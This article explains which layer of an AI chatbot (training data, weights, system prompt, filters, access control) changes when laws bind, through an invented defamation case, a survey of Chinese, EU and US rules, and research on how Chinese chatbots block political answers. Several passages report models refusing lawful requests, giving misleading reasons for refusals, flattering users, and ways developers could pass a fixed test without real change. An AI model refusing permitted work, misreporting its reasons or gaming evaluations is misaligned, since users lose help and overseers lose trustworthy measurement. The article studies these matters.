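# Which layer changes when AI rules bind: training, weights, system prompts or filters

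## What are the layers of an AI product, and how can one tell which has changed?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek are products built around a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting one small piece at a time. Governments and courts increasingly restrict what these products may say or do. China bans certain political content, European privacy law gives people rights over information about them, and individuals sue over false statements. To comply, a developer can change the model itself or only something around it. Users often cannot tell which happened, because either way the chatbot stops giving a certain answer. But the choice affects how far the change reaches, how easily somebody can undo it and whether it survives into the next version.

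A *layer* is a place where the developer can change an AI product's behaviour: the training data, the weights, the system prompt, a filter or an access control. An invented case shows how they differ. A few web pages confuse Clara Lindqvist, a surgeon, with someone else, and a chatbot now tells people who ask about her that a court convicted her of fraud. She complains, and an authority orders the developer to ensure that the chatbot never says this again.

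### One question on its way through a chatbot

Suppose a user types "Who is Clara Lindqvist?" The question first goes through *access control*, which limits who may use a function or where, such as an age check, a paid tier or a block by country. For example, Anthropic offers its model Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations that it has verified, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* for November 2026. In the country that issued the order, the developer could switch off questions about private individuals, but people everywhere else would still read that Lindqvist is a fraudster.

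The next layer is an input *filter*. A filter is a separate program, anything from a word list to a second model, that checks inputs or outputs and blocks some of them. A word list containing "Clara Lindqvist" would stop the question before the model received it. Such a list is easy to run but crude, because it also blocks questions from patients who want her clinic's address and misses a question about "the surgeon in that fraud case".

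If the question passes, the product puts a *system prompt* in front of it, which contains instructions from the developer that guide the model without changing its weights. The developer could add a line telling the model not to state that Lindqvist was convicted. That takes minutes, but it works only as long as the model follows the instruction, and a persistent user may find a way round it. The product may also add other material here, such as earlier messages, stored notes about the user or web pages from a search. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes this material from the information in the weights. A web search could bring back the false story about Lindqvist even if the weights contained nothing about her.

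All this text then goes to the model. The model uses its *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, to calculate how likely each possible next word, or part of a word, is. The product picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The picking involves chance, so the chatbot might mention the conviction in three answers out of ten. The model's *raw output* is what it produces before any filter alters or blocks it.

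An output filter checks that text before the user sees it. It suits the Lindqvist order better than an input filter does because it can catch the accusation whatever question prompted it. If the filter is a language model, it can also catch the accusation when it is worded differently. An output filter can still let the clinic's address through. Developers don't always filter this precisely, and ChatGPT has cut off whole answers when they reached certain people's names.

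The system prompt, filters and access controls together form the *wrapper*, which is everything around the unchanged weights. A model's *disposition* is how it tends to behave across many situations because of its weights, without a wrapper. If the developer carries out the order entirely in the wrapper, the model's disposition to call Lindqvist a fraudster does not change.

### Where the weights come from

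To change the weights, the developer has to go back to training. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* divides the work into preparing data, pretraining and post-training. When preparing data, the company collects text and discards material such as hate speech, adult content, spam and sites that aggregate personal information. It also removes duplicates, which makes the model less likely to repeat its training data.

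The Lindqvist developer could delete the false pages at this stage, but this would only affect models trained afterwards. An existing model has no file on Lindqvist that someone could open and correct. OpenAI says its models keep no copies of the training data, only numbers that training has adjusted to reflect patterns. Lin cautions that language models can still reproduce snippets of their training text, especially famous passages and boilerplate, although most output recombines patterns from many sources.

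*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage, where a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. OpenAI illustrates it with the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's early guesses are close to random, but training adjusts its numbers little by little over millions of sentences, until "right" and "around" become likely continuations and nonsense becomes unlikely. The accusation against Lindqvist got into the model the same way, because her name appeared near "convicted" on enough pages to make that word a likely continuation of sentences about her.

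*Post-training* then adjusts the weights so that the model follows instructions, refuses some requests and responds in a certain manner. In one method, the model trains on example questions with good answers. In another, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and their preferences become a reward signal. The developer could write a few hundred examples in which the model describes Lindqvist correctly or declines to discuss her record.

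Post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so Lin argues that it can't be removed like a filter to leave a neutral model. Because its effects can't be cleanly separated from that knowledge and those skills, training on the Lindqvist examples might also make the model reluctant to discuss other surgeons. A narrower technique, *unlearning*, changes trained weights so that the model no longer shows particular knowledge or abilities. In principle, it comes closest to what Lindqvist wants.

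### What survives a download, a new prompt or a new model

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run these *open-weight models* without the developer's wrapper. Businesses that build on a closed model usually reach it through an API, which lets other software connect to it, and write their own system prompts. Every developer eventually replaces its models. The Lindqvist fix holds up differently in each of these cases.

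| Where the fix sits | Someone downloads the weights | Someone replaces the system prompt | The developer releases a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Gone | Stays, if it also covers the API | Stays, if the developer keeps it in place |
| Input or output filter | Gone | Stays, if it also covers the API | Stays, if the developer keeps it in place |
| System prompt | Gone | Gone | Stays if the developer copies the line, though the new model may follow it less well or better |
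| Post-training or unlearning | Stays, until further training weakens it | Stays, though a new prompt may draw the claim out | Gone, if the developer starts from fresh weights and does not repeat the work |
| Training data | Stays | Stays, unless the new prompt contains the claim | Stays, if the developer reuses the cleaned data and no new page repeats the claim |

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied political refusals in ten models. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* points out that a restriction on the developer's own servers affects only the developer's own service, while a restriction in the weights is present in every copy of the model. A national rule that leads to restrictions in the weights can therefore shape answers in countries whose legislators never considered it. One model can also be subject to both kinds of restriction, as Lin describes for the Chinese open-weight model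 DeepSeek-R1.

### What a model knows, what it will do and what users see

The order in the Lindqvist case could have any of three aims. The authority may want the false association between her name and the fraud removed from the model altogether, which concerns what the model has learned. It may instead want the model to stop making the accusation, even if the association remains in the weights, which concerns how the model behaves. Or it may only want to keep the public from reading the accusation, which concerns what users see.

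An output filter fully achieves the last aim but does nothing for the other two. Post-training can change what the model is willing to do while leaving its knowledge largely in place. To remove knowledge, the developer needs cleaner data and a new training run, or unlearning that works. OpenAI says it pursues two of the aims. It filters personal information out of training data and trains its models not to answer requests for private information about individuals.

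A model may refuse a request even when it has the relevant knowledge. Liu and colleagues gave four Chinese models a set of lawful political requests, such as help with a petition or a critical text, and the models refused many of them. The researchers then asked the models only to classify how far each request involved organizing other people. Three of the four never refused this task, and those three correctly labelled political criticism as non-organizing 95.2% of the time. So they could draw this distinction, but their refusals often did not reflect it. Similarly, a chatbot that will not answer "Was Clara Lindqvist convicted?" might still put her name on a list of surgeons with criminal records, which would show that the model still associated her with a conviction.

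### Why a refusal does not reveal its layer

Suppose the developer has acted, and the user now sees the message "I can't help with questions about this person." An input filter may have sent that message without running the model. The model may have written it because of a line in the system prompt, or because post-training taught it to. An output filter may have replaced a full answer with it.

The form of a refusal sometimes hints at which layer produced it. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system that regularly asks models to repeat passages from Wikipedia and records when they decline. DeepSeek's API often returned an error code with the words "Content Exists Risk", and at other times refused in an ordinary sentence. GPT-5 also gave both kinds of refusal. Language models don't issue error codes, so the codes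 very probably came from software around the model. The source of an ordinary sentence is harder to identify, because a filter can also send a prewritten sentence.

The stated reason doesn't help much either. GPT-4.1 declined to repeat the article on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, giving its length as the reason, yet it repeated longer articles in more than 380 cases. GPT-5 declined to repeat a passage on the "Weinstein effect", which names people accused of sexual misconduct, giving as its reason that the allegations "could be defamatory". This refusal closely resembles the Lindqvist case and looks like trained caution about real people. But Dai and colleagues found the caution inconsistent, since the model repeated many other pages about public figures, and they do not treat such explanations as accounts of what happened inside the model.

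Refusal counts have the same problem. Liu and colleagues counted blocks by a provider's content-review system as refusals, along with refusals written by the models. That is sensible for measuring what users can get, but the resulting percentage doesn't separate the two layers.

### Tests open to an outsider

Outsiders therefore can't tell from a refusal alone which layer has changed. The most direct test is to put the same question to the same weights by different routes. If the accusation against Lindqvist appears in the downloaded model's answer but not in the app's, the fix is in the wrapper. With closed models, outsiders can only compare the app with the API, and the two can differ greatly. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 20-turn conversations in which a simulated user showed signs of delusion or conspiracy thinking. ChatGPT-4o referred this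 user to outside help 40 times as often in the app as through the API, although OpenAI offers that API version specifically for evaluating the app's behaviour.

The gap between an app and its API does not always run in the same direction. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, had chatbots judge the same personal conflict as told by each side, and counted how often a chatbot cleared both narrators. Across four products, the apps were generally more flattering than the APIs. DeepSeek reversed the pattern on this measure, clearing both narrators 43% of the time in the app and 82.3% through the API. No standard correction to API results can therefore predict what the app will do.

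A gap between app and API does not show which part of the wrapper caused it, or even that the wrapper did. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to the apps and APIs of seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, within seconds of each other. Putting publicly circulating copies of the apps' system prompts in front of the API requests narrowed the gap only from 6.5 percentage points to 6.4. This suggests that the system prompts were not the main cause, but does not rule them out, because the copies may have been incomplete or out of date. The researchers also list nine stages at which app and API may differ. They could not observe some of these, including the weights, so a company may be running a different version of the model in its app.

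*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports that in November 2025 xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim about equally strongly through the API (scoring 74.8) and on the web (71.7). In the next round of tests, the API score was still about 75, but the web average had dropped to 5.5, with many answers scoring zero. The comparison shows that something changed on the web side only. A new system prompt or filter is the natural guess, but xAI could also have swapped the model behind the website.

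The traffic between the company's server and the user's browser can sometimes show whether a filter acted, and researchers have used it to study Chinese services. Many chatbots send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it. If the browser receives "Lindqvist was convicted of" and then a command to delete the text, an output filter removed a claim the model had written. A refusal that arrives faster than the model could have written it suggests an input filter. The method fails when the server holds back the whole answer until every check is complete, because the browser then receives only the final message, whether it came from a filter or the model.

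One answer is weak evidence, and repeating and rewording the question takes almost no effort. When their monitor detected new refusals of pages about abortion, Dai and colleagues ran several requests 100 times each. GPT-4.1 refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated control page. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, so a tester who tried only once could have reported either result. The regular monitoring had never caught it refusing that page.

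Rewording a request shows what triggers a refusal. In Lindqvist's case, a tester might misspell her name, describe her without naming her, or put another surgeon's name in the same sentence. If a misspelling brings the accusation back, a word list is the likely cause. Liu and colleagues used a strict version of this method, changing only the place names and the word for the government in otherwise identical requests. The Chinese models refused about 62 percentage points more often when the cities were Chinese. As the researchers acknowledge, this identifies the trigger but not the layer, because a filter and a trained model can both react to a city's name. Testers also have to look for evasive answers. In Chinese, 23% of the models' political answers avoided the request without refusing it, compared with 2% in English.

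Published system prompts let an outsider read one layer directly. A line about Lindqvist there would document the instruction, but the absence of one would show little. For current models, Anthropic's collection, *System prompts*, includes one version of the core prompt, which applies to some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use versions that Anthropic does not publish, and updates to the published prompts do not apply to the API.

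Another approach compares versions from before and after a rule, but this can easily mislead. In the week of September 2, 2025, GPT-5's refusals on abortion pages rose from 0% to 20%, just as Texas legislators passed a bill against mail-order abortion medication. OpenAI had announced no change, and Dai and colleagues say they can only speculate about the cause. Behaviour also changes a great deal for reasons outsiders never learn. Kirgis and colleagues compared tests of one GPT-5 API version from August and October 2025. Harmful behaviours outweighed protective ones roughly ten to one in August, and the ratio was about the reverse in October. If a new law had taken effect in September, it would have appeared very effective. A before-and-after comparison is convincing only with many measurements both before and after the rule, and preferably with a similar model that the rule does not cover.

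The remaining source is the companies' own documents, which are often the only evidence about training data. They can show that a developer filters a certain kind of material or trains its models to decline certain requests, but they are general, and companies write them with regulators and customers in mind. On its page, for example, OpenAI explains how people can object when ChatGPT's answers contain their personal information, and promises to assess each request case by case. It does not specify whether a successful objection leads to a filter, a change to the weights or a deletion from the next training set, so Lindqvist could win her case without knowing which of these had happened.

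## Which layer do the rules name?

An authority that took up Clara Lindqvist's complaint could write its order in four ways. It could name a layer, by ordering the developer to delete the false pages from its training data. It could set a result, by forbidding the accusation and leaving the method to the developer. It could impose a duty of disclosure, by making the developer publish its instructions to the model about private individuals. Or it could impose a duty to follow a process, by requiring the developer to test for false accusations, decide what to do about them and keep records. Lindqvist would know in advance what was going to change only if the authority ordered the pages deleted.

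Most AI laws mix these duties, often within one article, so sorting the duties makes more sense than sorting the laws. Chinese texts name layers more often than European or American ones, and one Chinese text sets a numerical test for a model's raw output. European rules mostly prescribe a process, while American rules rely largely on disclosure.

### China

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) are the country's main rules for chatbots and took effect on August 15, 2023. They bind anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, including through an API. They do not cover research or internal use, as the law firm Han Kun (2023) points out.

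Article 4 requires services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and bars them from producing content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image, undermines national unity or promotes ethnic hatred, among other things. It doesn't prescribe how to do this. Developers must also take "effective measures" against discrimination when designing algorithms, selecting training data, building and optimizing the model, and running the service. The article therefore mentions nearly every layer but doesn't specify what developers must do at any of them.

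Article 7 names training data and applies only to that layer. Developers must use lawful sources, respect intellectual property, have consent or another legal ground for using personal information, and work to improve the data's truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity. The article does not explicitly order them to remove politically prohibited material.

Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to act promptly against it, for instance by stopping its generation or transmission, and also to make corrections through measures such as "model optimization training". An output filter can stop transmission, while optimization training changes the weights. A provider could argue from the words "such as" that some other correction is enough, but a provider that only blocks the answer has a weak case, since the article lists correction as a separate step.

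The other duties in the Chinese central government's measures concern oversight. Services that can influence public opinion need a security assessment and a filing with the authorities. Inspectors can require a provider to explain where its training data came from and how its staff labelled them. The authorities can order "technical measures" against a foreign service that breaks the rules, which in practice would mean that the state restricts access from outside the service. Penalties range from warnings to suspension of the service.

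The numbers are in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard (GB/T 45654-2025) that took effect on November 1, 2025. It lists 31 risks, including separatism, subversion, regional discrimination, defamation and the leaking of trade secrets. Some of the companies that have to meet the standard helped to draft it, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

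The standard is formally only a recommendation. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explainer on the 2024 draft, suggested that the standard might become binding in practice, because developers have to show how they meet it when they apply to launch a service. They submit their blocked keywords, test questions and data-labelling rules, and the authorities then run their own tests. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, reported that provincial regulators often demand higher scores than the draft requires.

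The requirements for training data are the most concrete. Before collecting anything, a developer must sample each source (a web domain, a data supplier or an open dataset). If more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", the developer may not collect from that source. After collection, it must sample again, with the same limit. It must then filter all the remaining data before training, using keywords, classification models, manual checks or other methods. A website with 4% prohibited content can therefore stay in the collection, but the developer must still try to remove that 4%. Under the standard's Appendix B, which describes how to check compliance and is only "for reference", at least 96% of a manually checked sample must be clean, and at least 98% of a larger sample checked automatically.

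The State Administration for Market Regulation's standard is less definite about the weights. During training, developers must treat output safety as one of the main measures of quality, but safety fine-tuning (further training on examples of acceptable answers) is listed only as one way to do this. Section 5.3 is stricter about running services. When monitoring reveals a safety problem, the developer must deal with it promptly, and the model "shall be optimized" through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other methods, so on this wording adding an entry to a word list is not enough.

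The check for section 5.3 is looser than the section itself. Appendix B requires assessors to look for a system that monitors inputs, emergency measures and records of how the developer handled problems, but not for evidence of retraining. A developer that responded to every incident by adding another filter rule could probably pass the check without meeting the section's requirement.

The standard also prescribes parts of the wrapper. Providers must screen users' inputs with keywords, classification models or other means, suspend service to people who repeatedly enter prohibited material, and employ staff to monitor the service. If the model runs on a phone or another device, a security module there must check its output, for example against a word list, and fetch updates whenever the device is online. Appendix B recommends a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least weekly. Each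 of the eight risks in the group headed by subversion and separatism needs at least 200 keywords, and each of the nine kinds of discrimination needs at least 100. The standard does not mention system prompts.

The standard's best-known requirement is that at least 90% of "model-generated content" be free of all 31 risks. A note defines this content as what the model outputs directly, before any other processing. To measure the rate, the developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering every risk and updates it monthly. People grade the answers to at least 1,000 of these questions, software grades the answers to at least 1,000, and both sets of answers must meet the 90% threshold.

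A model that refused everything would pass that test, since a refusal contains no prohibited content. Appendix B therefore adds two more banks of at least 500 questions each. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample from one bank, and no more than 5% of a sample from the other. The questions it has to answer cover subjects such as China's political system, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", so developers can't meet the standard by making the model refuse every question about China.

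### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, with heavier ones for models that may pose "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harm. CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Act is vague about how to meet these duties. For example, it requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate risks but does not specify what this means in practice. In July 2025, the European Commission released a Code of Practice that provides this detail.

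The Code's chapter on safety and security is mostly about process. Providers identify risks, test for them, judge them against criteria set in advance, and may release the model only if the risks are acceptable. Commitment 5 requires mitigations that are "appropriate" and robust enough to withstand attackers who try to trick the model with prompts or retrain it. Its examples, none of them compulsory, come from nearly every layer: filtering the training data, filtering inputs and outputs, fine-tuning the model to refuse certain requests, and restricting the API to vetted users.

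However, the mitigations must also suit how the provider releases the model, which limits the choice somewhat. The provider of an open-weight model probably could not justify relying on a filter alone, since the filter does not come with the download.

Two other parts of the chapter let outsiders examine more than the finished product. Providers must give some independent evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a "helpful-only" model, which has not learned to refuse harmful requests. Providers are exempt if their model counts as at least as safe as a suitable comparison model. They must also send the EU's AI Office a report that describes the training method and data, lists the topics on which the model should refuse, and includes the system prompt. The Code therefore requires providers to disclose the system prompt but does not include it in the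 list of example mitigations. The public sees much less than the AI Office, and CSET criticises the chapter for requiring published summaries only in limited circumstances.

On copyright, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) does name a layer, the collection of training data. Signatories promise that their crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for training, will not bypass paywalls, will skip sites that courts or public authorities have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale infringers, and will obey robots.txt, a file in which a website states what automated visitors may collect. The promises also cover crawlers run on a signatory's behalf, but not datasets that somebody else has already scraped. Copyright law still applies to those datasets.

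A further measure requires signatories to use "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. It does not specify which safeguards to use, so they could include removing duplicates from the training data, further training or an output filter. But the measure also applies when a signatory supplies the model to another company, so a filter only in the signatory's own chatbot would seem insufficient.

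Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. CSET describes the incentive to sign as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company following the Code complies with the Act. The Code's own list of objectives, in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, is more cautious and includes a warning that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies that do not sign must meet the same legal obligations in another way.

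Those obligations became enforceable on August 2, 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Every provider of a general-purpose model must also publish a summary of the model's training content, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives a later deadline of August 2, 2027 for models released before August 2, 2025.

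The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, interprets the AI Office as expecting companies either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters by other means. If he is right, the Code's content matters even to companies that refused to sign it.

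The EU has also added a rule about what AI systems produce. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the AI Act, prohibits AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a provider breaks the ban if the system is intended for this purpose, or if its design, training, architecture or functions make such images foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures".

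This list includes training as a possible source of the danger, but the provider does not have to address the danger there. An image generator whose weights can produce such pictures stays lawful as long as it has adequate safeguards in any layer. The standard for adequacy is less clear. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* criticised the earlier proposals for giving too little detail about what counts as adequate, and pointed out that no safeguard can prevent such images completely.

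ChatGPT also has duties under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) reported that the Commission designated it as a very large service on August 31, 2026, the first AI chatbot to be designated. The Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine to fit it into a law written for platforms and search engines. OpenAI has until the end of December to comply. It must then assess and reduce the service's risks in areas such as illegal content, effects on minors, users' wellbeing and elections. This duty is to follow a process and covers the whole service, so a change to the app can count as much as a change to the model.

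### The United States

The main American laws on advanced models give developers little direction on where to make changes. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Companies choose their own mitigations, but can face a civil penalty if they ignore their framework. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which takes effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

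California's SB 243 is closer to a content rule. As signed in October 2025, it applies to companion chatbots, which simulate an ongoing social relationship with the user. Operators must have and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. Ordinary software can send the reminder, and an output filter can block the images. An operator could train its model to handle these conversations better, but the law does not require it.

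Federal procurement rules come closest to naming the system prompt. The executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Vendors may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order told the Office of Management and Budget to write guidance that lets vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations and, where practicable, avoids requiring them to disclose the weights. The office issued its guidance in December 2025.

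This makes sense commercially, since weights are valuable and almost impossible for a procurement officer to interpret. But it focuses attention on the system prompt, the easiest layer to edit. A vendor can delete a slanted instruction and show the agency a system prompt without it, even if the model learned the same slant in training. Only the evaluations would reveal that, and the order lists them as one of several options.

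### The duties side by side

| Text | Names a layer | Sets a result | Requires disclosure | Requires a process | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, Interim Measures | Training data; further training as an example of a correction | No prohibited content | Training data explained to inspectors | Security assessment and filing | Binding since August 2023 |
| China, GB/T 45654-2025 | Training data, input filters, output checks on devices, further training after problems | 90% of raw output free of listed risks | Model information and limitations for users | Testing, monitoring, new assessment after major updates | Recommended; in effect since November 2025 |
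| EU, Code of Practice | Collection of training data | Acceptable risk; no infringing copies in outputs | System prompt and training method to the AI Office | Risk assessment before and after release | Voluntary; the Act behind it enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU, ban on sexual deepfakes | None | No such images without adequate safeguards | None | None | Amending regulation in force since July 2026 |
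| EU, Digital Services Act duties for ChatGPT | None | None specific to the model | Not the main duty | Assess and reduce risks | OpenAI must comply by the end of December 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | None | None | Framework, model reports, incidents | Follow the published framework | Signed September 2025 |
| New York, RAISE Act | None | None | Framework and incidents | Follow the published framework | Takes effect January 2027 |
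| California, SB 243 | None | No explicit images for known minors, by reasonable measures | Protocol for the public | Protocol on suicide and self-harm | Signed October 2025 |
| US, procurement order | None | Truthful and neutral answers | System prompt, specifications or evaluations | Contract terms | Federal purchases only |

### Do rules about results invite the cheapest layer?

One objection to rules about results is that they encourage developers to do as little as possible. If the law covers only what reaches the user, a quickly written filter can satisfy it as well as months of retraining. At least one large developer has openly preferred such rules. Bit Wise quotes a 2024 article in which Alibaba asked the authorities not to control training data too tightly and to rely more on restricting output.

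The Chinese pass rate is also a rule about results, yet an output filter can't satisfy it. Suppose a model gives prohibited answers to 200 of 1,000 test questions, and a filter catches all of them. Users never see a prohibited answer, but the model still fails because its raw output is only 80% clean. The developer has to reduce the 200 to 100 with a change that acts before the answer leaves the model. The filter can then handle the rest. The cheapest way to comply therefore depends on where the regulator measures the result.

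Measuring raw output does not force the developer to retrain, though. The definition in the State Administration for Market Regulation's standard excludes any processing after the model answers, but a system prompt acts earlier, and neither the definition nor the test method requires assessors to remove it. A developer might get from 80% to 90% by adding a few lines on which subjects to avoid, without changing the model's weights. Input filters raise a similar problem, because a blocked question yields no raw output to grade. To close both gaps, a regulator would have to test the model without a system prompt or filters.

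The test is also fairly easy to prepare for. Bit Wise found that developers nearly always run it themselves, although the standard's draft also allowed them to hire an outside agency. The final standard suggests using a bank of risky test questions to improve the model and then testing it again. It doesn't require developers to use different questions for training and grading, so a model could learn to handle the questions in the bank and still fail when someone rewords them. The authorities' pre-launch tests may catch some of this, but CSET's introduction to its translation of the standard says it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter requirements, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they replace their models.

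European and Californian rules on results leave more room for filters. The Code's copyright measure refers to what "models" generate, which could support a demand to change the model itself, but it sets no pass rate and has no definition that rules out a filter. The test under the ban on sexual deepfakes is whether safeguards are adequate, and under SB 243 it is whether measures are reasonable. A filter that works well could meet either test.

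Rules that require a process can be more demanding than rules that require a result. The Code's safety chapter has no equivalent of the 90% threshold, but it requires mitigations to withstand deliberate attack. A word list that fails when a user misspells a name would not meet that requirement, however well it performed on a fixed set of questions. The provider would need a better filter, a change to the weights or both, and would have to justify its choice to the AI Office.

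## Where do Chinese chatbots block political answers?

Chinese chatbots rely heavily on filters to keep political content from users, and these filters act at several points between the question and the finished answer. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, by Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, presented at a security conference in February 2026, provides the most detailed evidence and covers five services: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao (ByteDance), Kimi (Moonshot AI) and Qwen (Alibaba).

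The researchers worked with three experts on Chinese information controls to choose 80 questions that seemed likely to trigger censorship. They wrote each question in English, simplified Chinese (used in mainland China) and traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan and Hong Kong), for a total of 240 queries. They used a program to type each query into each service's website five times between March 9 and 16, 2025, with web search turned on. They also decrypted and recorded the traffic between the company's server and their browser to compare what the server sent with what the page displayed.

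One question was "Who is the leader of China?" Qwen's server sent the browser an answer that named Xi Jinping as president, but the page ended up showing a connection error and a warning that "output text data may contain inappropriate content". Anyone looking only at the screen would have concluded that Qwen could not or would not answer, although the model had answered correctly.

### Four points between question and answer

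In a normal exchange, the browser sends the question, the service may search the web and send back the results, and the server then sends the model's answer in small pieces. Ablove and colleagues found blocks at four points in this sequence.

An input block happens before the chatbot searches or answers. DeepSeek and Kimi sent an error naming a content filter in place of the first words of the answer. Qwen rejected the request with an error that gave the stage as "input". Doubao and Baidu-Chat sent no such error, so the researchers inferred the block from other signs, mainly a pop-up that suggested changing the subject before any real answer had begun.

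Baidu-Chat also blocked answers at the search stage. Its server sent the search term, then ended the exchange without sending any results. The researchers consider this similar to an input block because Baidu-Chat uses the user's own question as the search term.

DeepSeek, Kimi and Baidu-Chat sometimes blocked an answer after the search, when the browser had received a list of links but no part of the answer. DeepSeek then sent its content-filter error, and Kimi sent a command to remove the search results, followed by an error. Baidu-Chat sent a refusal all at once instead of bit by bit, which suggests prewritten text but is weaker evidence than an error code.

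The last point where chatbots block answers is the output, after the server has sent some or all of the answer. Blocked DeepSeek answers ended with the code "content_filter" instead of the usual "stop". Qwen returned an error that gave the stage as "output". Doubao stopped mid-answer and added a stock apology. Baidu-Chat sent the complete answer, but the page displayed only part of it, sometimes just a word or two. The researchers ruled out a slow browser as the cause because the same queries were cut short in repeated runs.

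In their conference talk, Ablove and colleagues showed that part of an answer can reach the browser before an output block. After a question about mass surveillance in China, the server sent links to Wikipedia and Human Rights Watch, then several sentences about surveillance, including the detention of Muslims in Xinjiang, and then an error.

When DeepSeek blocked a user's input, it displayed an ordinary sentence without a warning, so only someone inspecting the network traffic could tell this apart from a blocked output or a refusal written by the model.

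### How often each service blocked

The table counts a query if the service blocked it in at least one of the five runs. The percentages in the last column are shares of all of that service's blocks.

| Service | English (of 80) | Simplified Chinese (of 80) | Traditional Chinese (of 80) | Total (of 240) | Most common point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 | Output (79%) |
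| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 | Output (53%) |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 | Output (62%) |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 | Input (74%) |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 | Input (89%) |

These are large differences for companies under the same national rules, but they do not rank the services by openness. Doubao may have blocked little because its filter was lenient, or because its model avoided sensitive subjects and left little to block. The totals also do not measure how often these services block political questions in general, since the researchers picked questions to set off the filters.

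DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao blocked the same queries at the input stage in all five runs. In both Chinese scripts, all four blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and "What does 'May 35th' mean?", a coded reference to June 4, the date of the massacre. Baidu-Chat had only one input block in the whole study.

This regularity suggests word lists, as do two other findings. Every query blocked at the input contained at least one combination of keywords that triggered the filter by itself. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao also each blocked the same questions in both Chinese scripts but a largely different set in English. In English, Qwen even blocked two questions about disputed sovereignty that it usually answered in full in Chinese. Separate lists for each language would explain these differences, though the researchers could not see the filters.

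Output blocks were much less consistent. Counting a query once for each service that blocked it, the services blocked answers to 349 queries at least once, but only 29 in all five runs. This is probably because the model's answer varies from run to run. The most consistent blocks were on questions that are hard to answer without mentioning a sensitive name or subject. For instance, DeepSeek blocked its answer to "Who is the leader of China?" in at least four of the five runs in every language. When an answer got through, the filter may have missed something objectionable, or the model may not have written anything objectionable.

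### What the deleted answers say about the weights

The output blocks show that the weights of all five models still produced text that the services could not display. For DeepSeek and Qwen, the text that arrived before a block was on average nearly as long as a full answer.

A blocked answer may only have been the model's summary of web search results. Excluding queries blocked at the input, the service blocked 73.5% of answers at the output when DeepSeek had completed a search and 11.7% when it had skipped the search. Some of this gap may exist because DeepSeek searched more often for certain questions. The 11.7% matters more here because the model wrote those answers without search results to summarise, and the filter still removed them.

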